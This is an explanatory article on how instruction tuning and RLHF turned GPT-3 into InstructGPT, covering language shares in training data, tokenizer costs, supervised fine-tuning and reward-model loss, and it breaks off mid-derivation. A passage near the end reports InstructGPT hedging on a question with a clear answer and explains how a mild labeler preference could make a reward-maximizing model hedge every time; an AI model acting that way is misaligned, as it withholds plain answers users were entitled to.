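# Instruction tuning and RLHF in InstructGPT and GPT-3.5, and their effect on languages other than English

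## Pretraining, instructions and the languages of GPT-3

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2022. It began as GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how further training on human-written answers and human ratings turned GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. OpenAI used much the same procedure to train the GPT-3.5 models, which ran the first version of ChatGPT later that year. The people who wrote and rated the answers worked almost entirely in English, which leaves open what such a model learns to do when somebody writes to it in Swedish or Swahili.

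The part of the procedure that uses ratings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues developed the technique in 2017 for simple simulated robots and Atari games, and by 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues were using it to train models that summarize text. Ouyang and colleagues extended it from summaries to the full range of tasks that OpenAI's customers asked for.

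Any effect of those ratings on Swedish or Swahili depends on what GPT-3 had already learned of the two languages in pretraining.

### From predicting text to following instructions

A language model handles text as tokens, fragments that may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a single byte. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

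$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, or weights) to give real text a high probability. It minimizes the sum of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ over a very large body of text. To generate text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and Brown, Mann and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

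Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. In the older practice, which Brown and colleagues wanted to avoid, each task needed its own set of thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on examples that pair many kinds of instructions with good answers, so one round of training covers many tasks.

A base model needs instruction tuning because nothing in its pretraining objective refers to instructions. One of the sample prompts in Ouyang et al. is a request for five ideas on how to regain enthusiasm for one's career. On the web, a line like that could introduce a list of five ideas, but it could also appear in a list of essay topics or open a forum post whose next sentence complains about the boss. A base model spreads its probability over all of these because each is a good continuation.

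Brown and colleagues had the same problem with LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage shows that the next word must end the sentence, so a plain language model also gives probability to words that would continue it. GPT-3 got 76.2% right without examples and 86.4% when the researchers put several solved fill-in-the-blank examples before the passage, with no change to the weights. A single example lowered accuracy to 72.5%. Before instruction tuning, few-shot prompting, which means putting several solved examples in the prompt, was the usual way to get a base model to perform a task. The gain from few-shot prompting suggests that some of the failures came from an unclear task rather than a lack of ability.

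Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 could carry out tasks in languages other than English if prompted carefully enough, but that it usually did not follow plain instructions in those languages. InstructGPT sometimes followed such instructions, although they were very rare in its tuning data.

### What GPT-3 read, by language

English made up 93% of GPT-3's training data by word count. For GPT-2, the previous model, OpenAI had filtered out other languages because it doubted that so small a model had room for them, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French. For GPT-3, it dropped the language filter but kept a quality filter. About 60% of the training examples came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest came from a second web collection, two collections of books and the English-language Wikipedia, so the other languages probably came mostly from Common Crawl. *The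 Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) compares the 93% with an estimate that English accounted for 44.9% of the internet in 2021.

The repository that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *GPT-3* (2020), includes statistics for every language in the mix. Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond English*, reproduce the counts for the languages they tested, among them these:

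| Language | Count (millions) | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| English | 181,015 | 92.64% |
| French | 3,553 | 1.82% |
| Romanian | 308 | 0.158% |
| Swedish | 221 | 0.113% |
| Chinese | 194 | 0.099% |
| Serbian | 53 | 0.027% |
| Hindi | 9 | 0.005% |
| Swahili | 0.6 | 0.0003% |
| Yoruba | 0 | 0% |

Croatian was not among the languages they tested; Serbian is its closest relative in the table. Mondshine and colleagues label the counts as tokens, but they are more likely words, since Brown and colleagues give the 93% "by word count". That would also partly explain why the counts total only about 197 billion when the model trained on 300 billion tokens, a mismatch that has puzzled other researchers. The label does not affect each language's share, which is what matters here.

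GPT-3's pretraining data contained 221 million words of Swedish but only about 600,000 words of Swahili, roughly the length of *War and Peace*. For each Swahili word, there were roughly 370 Swedish words and 300,000 English ones.

OpenAI has not published such counts for GPT-3.5. Researchers who study that model mostly use GPT-3's shares instead, as Mondshine and colleagues do. *All Languages Matter* (2023) also uses them, but explicitly warns that they are a reference and not evidence about ChatGPT. The same paper lists Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, at 89.70% English, so OpenAI's mix was not unusual for its time.

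### Why other languages cost more tokens

The imbalance also affects the tokens. GPT-3's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, uses byte-pair encoding. This method starts from single characters or bytes, merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) illustrates it with the string "she_shakes_shoes". The first merge joins *s* and *h*, the second joins the underscore to *sh*, and the third joins *e* and *s*, which reduces the string from sixteen characters to nine tokens.

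Strings that are frequent in the sample thus become single tokens. GPT-3 uses the tokenizer of GPT-2, which OpenAI built on almost purely English text. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), which infers the makeup of a tokenizer's training text from its merges, estimates the share of French, German and Swedish in that sample at 0.0% each. The tokenizer keeps most English words whole but splits Hindi words into small pieces, because each character of the Hindi script takes three bytes in UTF-8 and the vocabulary has few longer tokens to cover them. Churchill and Skiena found only 195 of some 61,000 possible three-byte characters in GPT-3's tokens. The tokenizer can still encode any text, since every single byte is a token, but it has to encode much of it in pieces smaller than a character.

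To compare how many tokens different languages need, Churchill and Skiena took 997 English sentences with human translations, divided the number of tokens in each translation by the number in the English original, and averaged the results. With GPT-3's tokenizer, Hindi needed 7.51 times as many tokens as English, and Shan, a language of Myanmar, needed 19 times as many. GPT-3 could attend to 2,048 tokens at once, so it could fit only as much Hindi text as would take about 270 tokens in English. Users who pay by the token also pay proportionally more.

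Script affects token counts more than the number of speakers does. Swedish, Danish and Norwegian need few tokens, while Hindi, Bangla and Urdu, with far more speakers, need many. Swahili also uses the Latin alphabet, so it probably avoids the highest counts, but Vietnamese, which uses that alphabet with many accented letters, still took 4.6 times as many tokens as English.

Balanced training data would narrow the gap in how well tokenizers compress different languages, but would not close it. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) offers English-heavy data as a hypothesis for the gap in ChatGPT's tokenizer, but the differences remained when the study built tokenizers on parallel text, which has the same content in every language. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) gave each language its own tokenizer, with the same amount of data and the same vocabulary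 size, and some languages still compressed much better than others.

Larger vocabularies have also narrowed the gap. Hindi's multiple fell from 7.51 to 4.83 with the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and to 1.59 with that of GPT-4o in 2024. *M-GATE* (2026) finds that no script takes more than 3.4 times as many tokens as English with Google's current tokenizer, whereas Khmer takes about 13 times as many with those of Mistral and NVIDIA.

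It is harder to establish whether long token sequences also make a model worse at a language, as well as slower and more expensive to use. Brown and colleagues suspected that the tokenizer was the reason GPT-3 translated poorly into Romanian, but did not test this. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) cites 2021 work by Rust and colleagues in which multilingual models did better in the languages that their tokenizers handled well. That is a correlation, and the amount of training text may explain it, because languages with good tokenizers usually have plenty of text too.

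### Low-resource languages and cross-lingual transfer

A language is low-resource for these models if the pretraining data contains little text in it, however many people speak it. *Goldfish* (2024) reports that the training data for XGLM, a multilingual model from 2022, held 71 gigabytes of Norwegian, which has 5.4 million native speakers, but only 0.01 gigabytes of Quechua, which has 7.3 million. Mondshine and colleagues set the threshold for GPT-3 at 0.01% of the data, which makes Hindi and Swahili low-resource and Swedish high-resource. This threshold is arbitrary, and a language that is scarce in one model's data can be plentiful in another's.

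A model trained on very little Swahili can still work somewhat in the language through cross-lingual transfer, in which an ability or habit acquired in one language appears in another. Armengol-Estapé, de Gibert Bonet and Melero (2021), in *On the Multilingual Capabilities of Very Large-Scale English Language Models*, tested for this transfer in Catalan, which supplied 35 million words, or 0.018%, of GPT-3's data. They gave the base model a passage and a question in Catalan, with no solved examples, and scored the overlap between its answer and the correct one from 0 to 100 (the F1 score). The smallest of four GPT-3 models scored 5, the next two 10 and 17, and the largest 38. Two smaller multilingual models fine-tuned on Catalan questions reached 67.

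All four GPT-3 models were trained on the same Catalan text, so the researchers interpreted the steep rise as transfer from English that grows with model size. That is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that a larger model simply learns more from the same 35 million words. Catalan is also a favourable case because its close relatives French, Spanish and Italian each have over a billion words in the data, while Swahili has no close relative with that much text.

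Following requests and staying on topic are not obviously tied to English, so a model that learns these behaviors through RLHF on English examples might also show them in Swedish. But English feedback cannot teach the model Swahili words that were missing from its pretraining data.

### Understanding a language, writing it and choosing it

"Good at Swahili" can mean that a model understands Swahili, writes it well, or answers in it when the user wants Swahili, and a model can do some of these without the others.

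GPT-3's translations to and from Romanian, which had more text in the training data than Swedish, show the gap between understanding a language and writing it. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 39.5 from Romanian into English but only 21.0 from English into Romanian on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. BLEU scores for different target languages are not strictly comparable. But the best systems trained specifically for translation, which Brown and colleagues list for comparison, scored 39.9 and 38.5, so Romanian is not inherently so much harder to produce.

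Free writing makes a model look better, since the model can stick to what it does well. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues mixed 60 Catalan sentences by GPT-3 with 60 from real news and had people rate each from 1 to 5. GPT-3 averaged 3.83 against 4.49 for the human sentences, and a third of its sentences scored above the human average. About 13% of GPT-3's sentences, but none of the human ones, scored 2 or less. These low-scoring sentences contained gibberish, often a mixture of Catalan and English.

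The choice of language is a separate matter, because a model may be able to write in a language and still not use it. When Mondshine and colleagues told GPT-3.5 which language to answer in, it complied in 96% of cases for summaries but only 56% for questions about a passage. The lower figure may partly reflect conflicting instructions, because the prompt for questions also told the model to use only words from the passage, which in many trials was in a different language from the one requested. Still, one of the tested models chose English for a reason unrelated to competence, writing that it would label names in English because the last sentence was in English.

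Human ratings combine all of this into one score. Suppose that English feedback trained a model to stay in the user's language but did not improve its Swahili. Swahili speakers would still rate its answers higher than those of a model that kept lapsing into English.

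## InstructGPT's data, its labelers and supervised fine-tuning

OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three stages, each with its own set of prompts. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trained GPT-3 on prompts paired with contractor-written answers, which Ouyang and colleagues call demonstrations. The other two stages made up the RLHF. OpenAI trained a reward model on contractors' rankings of answers, then used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

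### Where the prompts came from

OpenAI wanted to train on requests from real customers, but customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions, presumably because it followed them poorly. So OpenAI's contractors, called labelers, wrote the first prompts themselves. For "plain" prompts, they made up any task they liked, as long as the tasks varied. For "few-shot" prompts, they wrote an instruction such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet", along with several tweets and the right label for each. For "user-based" prompts, they worked from the uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. One labeler first rewrote those applications as vague tasks to keep them anonymous.

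OpenAI trained a first model on this material with SFT alone and released it in January 2021, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). Customers could now give it instructions, and their prompts became the main source of data. The researchers used only prompts from the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, where a pop-up warned users that OpenAI might train on what they typed. They dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most about 200 from each customer, and removed personal information from the training prompts.

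| Training set | Prompts by labelers | Prompts by customers | Total | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Labelers wrote 89% of the prompts for SFT but none of those for PPO. The SFT total overstates the variety of tasks, because the researchers made several training examples out of each few-shot prompt. For instance, they could turn an instruction with five tweets and their answers into five examples, each with a different tweet as the question and the other four as context.

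Labelers sorted the reward model's prompts by use. Generation, such as writing a story or an advertisement, made up 45.6%, followed by open questions (12.4%), brainstorming (11.2%), chat (8.4%), rewriting (6.6%) and summarization (4.2%). The rest were classification, questions about a given text, extraction and a catch-all category. The PPO prompts had a similar mix. *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022) reports from a talk that Long Ouyang, first author of the InstructGPT paper, suspected this variety was why the model could follow instructions in other languages at all. OpenAI did not test this by training a model on a narrower mix.

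### The languages of the prompts

Ouyang and colleagues ran langid.py, a program that guesses the language of a text, on all the instructions in their data. It classified about 96% of 110,000 items as English. The three training sets and their validation sets (prompts held back to check progress) total 112,801 prompts, so the count probably covers all of them. The researchers thought the program had mistaken some English for other languages and that the true share of English might be 99% or higher.

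That leaves roughly 1,100 to 4,400 items for all other languages together, or fewer if English was above 99%. The paper reports at least 20 such languages but names 36, from Spanish, French and German to Swedish, Croatian, Swahili and Tibetan. An even split among the 36 would give each about 30 to 120 items, but the split was surely uneven, and the paper gives no count for any single language. Some languages on the list may not have been in the data at all, since a handful of misidentified prompts would be enough to add Swahili or Tibetan. A quarter of the reward model's training prompts were no longer than 20 tokens, and a program can easily misidentify the language of a few words or a name.

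Few of these non-English items can have come with a demonstration. If other languages had the same 1% to 4% share of the SFT set as of the whole dataset, about 130 to 510 of the 12,725 SFT examples were not in English. The true number may be lower, because primarily English-speaking labelers wrote most of the SFT prompts.

The count misses some text in other languages because it covers instructions but not answers. For example, one of the paper's sample prompts asks, in English, for an English sentence to be translated into Spanish. InstructGPT may therefore have had more practice at writing other languages on request than at answering people who wrote in them.

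### The labelers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. OpenAI kept the team small so its researchers could stay in close contact with people who did the work full time.

Applicants took a four-part screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts and stated the topics or cultural groups for which they could recognize sensitive speech. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement or higher with their own judgments on the flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written replies. None of the four criteria covered the languages an applicant could read or write.

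Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of those, 22% (four people) were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and 5% (one person) each were Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean. Three quarters of the respondents were under 35. Many probably spoke a language besides English, but neither Bengali nor Filipino is among the 36 prompt languages that the paper names. No respondent came from a country where Swedish, Croatian or Swahili is a main language, although more than half of the team did not answer the survey.

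The labelers had to infer what the person behind each prompt wanted, including unstated expectations such as a true answer. OpenAI told them to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Under the evaluation guidelines in the paper, labelers were to be "sensitive to internationality", for example by not assuming that "football" means American football. The guidelines don't state which language an answer should be in, so labelers had no rule for how severely to judge a fluent English answer to a Swedish question.

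Two labelers agreed on which answer was better 72.6% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had chosen at random. OpenAI's researchers had agreed at about the same rate, 73%, in the earlier work on summaries. A second group of labelers, whom OpenAI did not screen and who produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Nearly all the prompts behind these figures were in English. OpenAI collected only one labeler's opinion for most comparisons, so there was usually no second opinion to offset an unusual judgment on a rare kind of prompt.

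Prompts in other languages got less careful attention than English ones. According to a footnote in the paper, OpenAI generally told labelers to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise for, though labelers sometimes used a translation service for simple instructions in languages they did not speak. Someone who reads a Swahili answer through a translator can tell whether it is on topic but will have trouble judging the quality of the Swahili, since the translation may hide clumsy grammar. The paper does not report how many prompts labelers skipped or translated. If they skipped many, other languages may make up a smaller share of the ranked prompts than of the prompts customers sent.

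This rule did not apply to the PPO prompts, because PPO needs no human-written answers or rankings for them. A Swahili prompt in the PPO set could therefore still affect the model, though only the reward model would score the response.

### How supervised fine-tuning works

SFT uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, applied to the demonstrations. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_1,\dots,y_m$ are the tokens of the demonstration and $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters, the usual loss for one example is

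$$L(\phi)=-\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p_\phi(y_t \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The sum runs over only the demonstration's tokens, with the prompt as context. Each training step raises the probability of the labeler's next token and so lowers that of the alternatives.

In one training prompt, a labeler asked for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. GPT-3 treated the recipe as unfinished and added a baking step. The labeler's demonstration lists the ingredients, so training on it makes an ingredient more likely at that point and another cooking step less likely. The finished InstructGPT still wrote the baking step before the list.

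Nearly all of InstructGPT's SFT data paired English prompts with English demonstrations. These examples fit both "answer in the language of the prompt" and "answer in English", and the loss is the same under either rule, so they could not train the model to favor one. Only the few examples in other languages could separate the rules, along with whatever the model retained from pretraining, where a text usually continues in the language it began in.

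The demonstrations were also short, averaging 38 tokens for labelers' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. Including the validation set, they totaled about 620,000 tokens, compared with the 300 billion used to train GPT-3. SFT of the largest model took about 0.13% as much computation as pretraining. OpenAI describes the whole tuning process as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because so little training can't teach many new ones.

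### Sixteen epochs and a rising validation loss

Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 epochs, or passes through the training data, gradually lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) to a tenth of its starting value. They also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage memorization. Training adjusted the 175-billion-parameter model after every eight examples, about 25,000 times in all.

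The loss on the validation set began to rise after the first epoch. This usually means that a model is overfitting, or memorizing its training examples at the expense of new ones, and training is usually stopped. The researchers continued because human ratings and reward-model scores kept improving. They chose the final version by its reward-model score, which had predicted human preferences better than the validation loss. The rankings used to train the reward model therefore influenced which supervised model was chosen, although the supervised models never trained on them.

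Ouyang and colleagues do not explain why the two kinds of measure diverged, but part of the reason is what the loss measures. Suppose that an answer can begin in two equally good ways, and that labelers use each half the time. A model that gives both a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that choice. If further training pushes the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05, the average loss rises to 1.52, because the loss is high whenever a labeler used the less probable opening. A reader who sees only the model's answer would notice no decline. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports a related result from pretraining, with ordinary language models whose validation loss rose while their scores on multiple-choice tests improved. The loss depends on the absolute probability of the right answer, but the test score depends only on whether that answer is more probable than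 the others, and its lead over them kept growing.

This explains how answers can stay good while the loss rises, but not why they would improve. Later experiments with much more extreme overfitting may help explain the improvement. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2024), researchers trained base models on a very small set of texts until they had overfitted it, and human annotators rated the models' writing higher than before. The models' predictions had become very sharp, with most of the probability on a single token. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) finds that sharpening alone is not the cause. In about 38% of steps, the overfitted model ranked a different token first than the original model did, and its text became less repetitive even as its loss on new text rose steeply. Both studies concern free continuation of text, so they show that writing can improve while loss rises, but don't prove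 that InstructGPT improved for the same reason.

More epochs are not always better, either. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a study of models that write code, the validation loss was lowest after one or two epochs. The researchers compared three versions, and the one from the third epoch did worst on both tests. They counted a problem as solved if any of a model's 100 attempts worked, which rewards variety, and a model with very sharp predictions lacks variety. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a pattern closer to OpenAI's. The loss was best at about two epochs and then worsened, while scores on the trained task held steady. But the models also got worse at following instructions outside that task, and more so with extra epochs. After 16 passes through mostly English demonstrations, OpenAI's largest SFT model was also worse than GPT-3 at translating French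 into English, the only benchmark in the InstructGPT paper that involves another language. It scored 36.9 BLEU to GPT-3's 38.9 without examples in the prompt, and 35.1 to 39.9 with them. The test requires a model to read French but not to write it, and the SFT model also fell behind GPT-3 on some English tests, so the drop may not be specific to French.

For PPO, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 again, this time for two epochs on the demonstrations instead of 16, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. For the largest model, they also used about half the peak learning rate. They had tried one and two epochs with 0%, 10% and 50% pretraining data. Only the 10% mix stood out in human ratings, and the results did not seem very sensitive to the choice. The "SFT model" in the paper's comparisons is therefore a separate fine-tuned version of GPT-3, not an earlier stage of InstructGPT. Any difference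 between the two in Swedish may come from reinforcement learning or from the lighter supervised training.

### Whose preferences the model learns

Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns the model with the preferences of a specific group of people rather than "human values" in general. The labelers shaped the model directly through their demonstrations and rankings. The researchers also shaped it by writing the guidelines and settling doubtful cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers decided what the prompts were about, and they were not typical of the public. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which favored people in the company's networks. The labelers could not see how a customer would use an answer, so they had to guess what the customer wanted.

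OpenAI's announcement goes further, stating that InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in English and "thus" is "biased towards the cultural values of English-speaking people". This is a reasonable expectation, but the announcement includes no measurement of it. "English-speaking people" is also a loose description of the labelers, since Filipinos and Bangladeshis outnumbered Americans among those surveyed. The language of the data and the culture of the people who produced it are separate influences. A Bangladeshi labeler who ranks English answers adds a view from outside the United States but doesn't teach the model what a good answer in Bengali looks like.

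OpenAI checked whether the model pleased only the people who had trained it. The unscreened second group of labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original team did. But both groups came from the same two suppliers and judged the same mostly English prompts, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Swedish or Swahili speakers would have preferred.

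## InstructGPT's reward model

People can often judge answers more easily than they can write good ones, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The second stage of InstructGPT's training used labelers' rankings of answers to train a reward model. This model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which should be higher for answers that people prefer. During PPO, it stands in for the labelers, who could not have rated every answer the language model produced.

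### Ranking four to nine answers

For each prompt, a labeler received between four and nine answers. Most came from supervised models, and some came from models that had already gone through PPO, since OpenAI could repeat the stages with fresh rankings. The labeler rated each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, then ranked all the answers from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality. It trained the reward model on the rankings, not the ratings.

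In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, the reward model trained on comparisons between two answers at a time. Ouyang and colleagues switched to rankings of four to nine answers to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 33,207 training prompts therefore yielded between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs before ties were removed.

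Few of these pairs were in languages other than English. If those languages made up 1% to 4% of the ranked prompts, as they did of the whole dataset, they had about 330 to 1,330 rankings in total. Dropping ties may have reduced their contribution further, because a labeler who could not tell which of two Swahili answers was better could mark them as tied, and the reward model then learned nothing from that pair.

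### The loss for a pair of answers

The reward model is a GPT-3 model with a different last layer. A language model's last layer turns the network's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI replaced it with a layer that outputs a single number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters.

To learn from rankings, the model needs a link between these numbers and people's choices. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden score and that the larger the gap between two scores, the more reliably people choose the higher one. If $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the other one, the probability of that choice is

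$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l)=\frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_w)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_w)}+e^{r_\theta(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss for one prompt is the average, over all its pairs, of the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(y_w,\,y_l)}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

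The number of pairs is $\binom{K}{2} = K(K-1)/2$, and the logarithm is natural. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average of this loss over all prompts.

| Score of the preferred answer minus score of the other | Probability given to the labeler's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.201 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.474 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| −0.5 | 38% | 0.974 |

### An example with four answers

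Suppose a labeler ranks four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the reward model scores them 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Three of the six pairs (AB, BC and CD) have a gap of 0.5, two (AC and BD) have a gap of 1.0, and AD has a gap of 1.5. The average loss is

$$\frac{3(0.474)+2(0.313)+0.201}{6}\approx 0.375$$

The reward model ranks every pair correctly, but the loss is still well above zero because the gaps between the scores are small. Wider gaps would lower the loss.

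If the model reverses the top two, scoring A at 0.5 and B at 1.0, the loss on AB rises from 0.474 to 0.974. The losses on the other five pairs add up to the same total as before, because A and B have only swapped scores. The average rises to 0.458, which is still lower than the 0.693 of a model that gives all four answers the same score.

For each pair, the loss pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other's down, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong order. That probability is 0.62 for the reversed pair AB but only 0.18 for BD, which the model ordered correctly with a gap of 1.5. Before the loss divides by six, the pushes from all six pairs add up to +1.27 for A, −0.17 for B, −0.27 for C and −0.83 for D. A moves up the most, as it should. The four pushes sum to zero, as they do for any ranking and any scores, so the loss never pushes all the scores for a prompt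 up or down together.

### One prompt at a time, one pass through the data

When Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. If a prompt has nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so after shuffling, the model could train on the same text in eight separate updates. The information in the pairs also overlaps heavily. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 orders, whereas 36 unrelated comparisons would have about 69 billion possible outcomes.

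The researchers therefore put all the pairs from one prompt into a single batch element, so they all contribute to the same update. This stopped the overfitting and saved computation, since the model processes each of the nine answers only once, rather than once for every pair it appears in. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps prompts with more answers from dominating the loss, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Without this division, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as one with four.

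Each batch held 64 prompts, so training took about 520 updates. OpenAI stopped after one epoch because further passes quickly raised the validation loss. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

OpenAI had accepted a rising validation loss for the supervised models because human ratings kept improving, but it had less reason to accept one for the reward model. A reward model that has memorized its training pairs tends to score new pairs far apart too, and when it ranks a pair wrongly, the loss grows almost as fast as the gap between the scores. PPO would then train the policy on these overconfident scores.

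### Why 6 billion parameters

OpenAI used one reward model with 6 billion parameters to train InstructGPT models of all three sizes: 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss, but their training was less stable. This made them less suitable as the starting point for PPO's value function, a model that predicts how high an answer will score. A reward model and value function of that size would also have greatly increased the computation PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably at many learning rates and led to equally strong InstructGPT models.

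"Equally strong" refers to tests on mostly English prompts. The reward model's smaller size may matter more in other languages. In the Catalan test by Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, the largest GPT-3 model scored more than twice as high as the next largest. InstructGPT may therefore have been able to write passable Catalan that its reward model handled poorly. OpenAI did not test this.

### Two accounts of the starting point

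According to the appendix of the InstructGPT paper, the final reward model started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on nine public datasets: ARC, BoolQ, CoQA, DROP, MultiNLI, OpenBookQA, QuAC, RACE and WinoGrande. Ouyang and colleagues write that they used this starting point mostly for historical reasons and that starting from GPT-3 or an SFT model gave similar results. The main text describes the reward model as an SFT model with its last layer removed, probably because it describes the general method rather than the model they actually used.

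All nine datasets are in English. Seven of them appear in *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2021), a survey by Dzendzik, Vogel and Foster. One of the seven, RACE, comes from school examinations in China, but these test English as a foreign language, according to *RACE* (2017). Of the other two datasets, MultiNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, and it draws on ten genres of written and spoken English, according to *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017). WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) notes that it measures progress only for English, which is why other researchers have translated it.

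The reward model's ability to process Swedish or Swahili therefore came almost entirely from pretraining. Starting from an SFT model would have changed little, since the demonstrations were also nearly all in English. The three starting points gave similar overall results, but these would hardly have reflected a difference confined to languages other than English.

### Accuracy on new labelers

To test whether the reward model had learned only the preferences of particular labelers, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labelers into five groups. They trained a reward model on the rankings of four groups and tested it on the fifth, holding out each group in turn. The models correctly predicted which of two answers a labeler preferred in 72.4% of comparisons for labelers in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the held-out group, compared with 50% for random guessing.

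These figures are close to 72.6%, the rate at which the labelers agreed with each other, so the reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler's choice would have. Because labelers disagreed, no model could have predicted every choice, but there may have been some room for improvement. If 84% of labelers would choose the same answer in every pair, two labelers picked at random would agree about 73% of the time ($0.84^2+0.16^2$), while a model that always picked the majority's choice would be right 84% of the time.

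The small drop in accuracy for held-out labelers shows that the reward model learned preferences that the labelers shared. However, the researchers split the data by labeler, not by language, so the result may not hold outside English. If other languages supplied 1% to 4% of the pairs, even a model that guessed at random on all of those pairs would have lost only 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of overall accuracy. That loss is similar in size to the margins of error, which were 0.4 points for the training groups and 0.9 for the held-out group. Later researchers have measured other reward models' accuracy in each language, but OpenAI published no such figures for this one.

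### Learning the labelers' habits

A highly accurate reward model reproduces the labelers' preferences, including any that users may not share. For example, InstructGPT tends to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed factors such as the weight of the ball, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it hedges partly because they instructed labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. The labelers may have favored hedged answers even when the question had a clear answer, and the reward model may have learned this preference. The researchers did not test this explanation.

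A mild preference among labelers could become a strong habit in the language model. Suppose labelers choose the hedged answer in 60% of pairs that differ only in hedging. The reward model's loss is lowest when the hedged answer scores higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$. A language model trained only to maximize this score would then hedge every time, rather than 60% of the time.

Labelers formed any habit of favoring hedged answers on mostly English text, but it could carry over to other languages. The reward model may also reward hedged answers in Swedish if it detects hedging by its meaning, but may not if it relies on English phrases such as "there is no clear answer".

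### Scores are comparable only within a prompt

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, points out, adding a constant that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. If $f(x)$ is that constant, it cancels:

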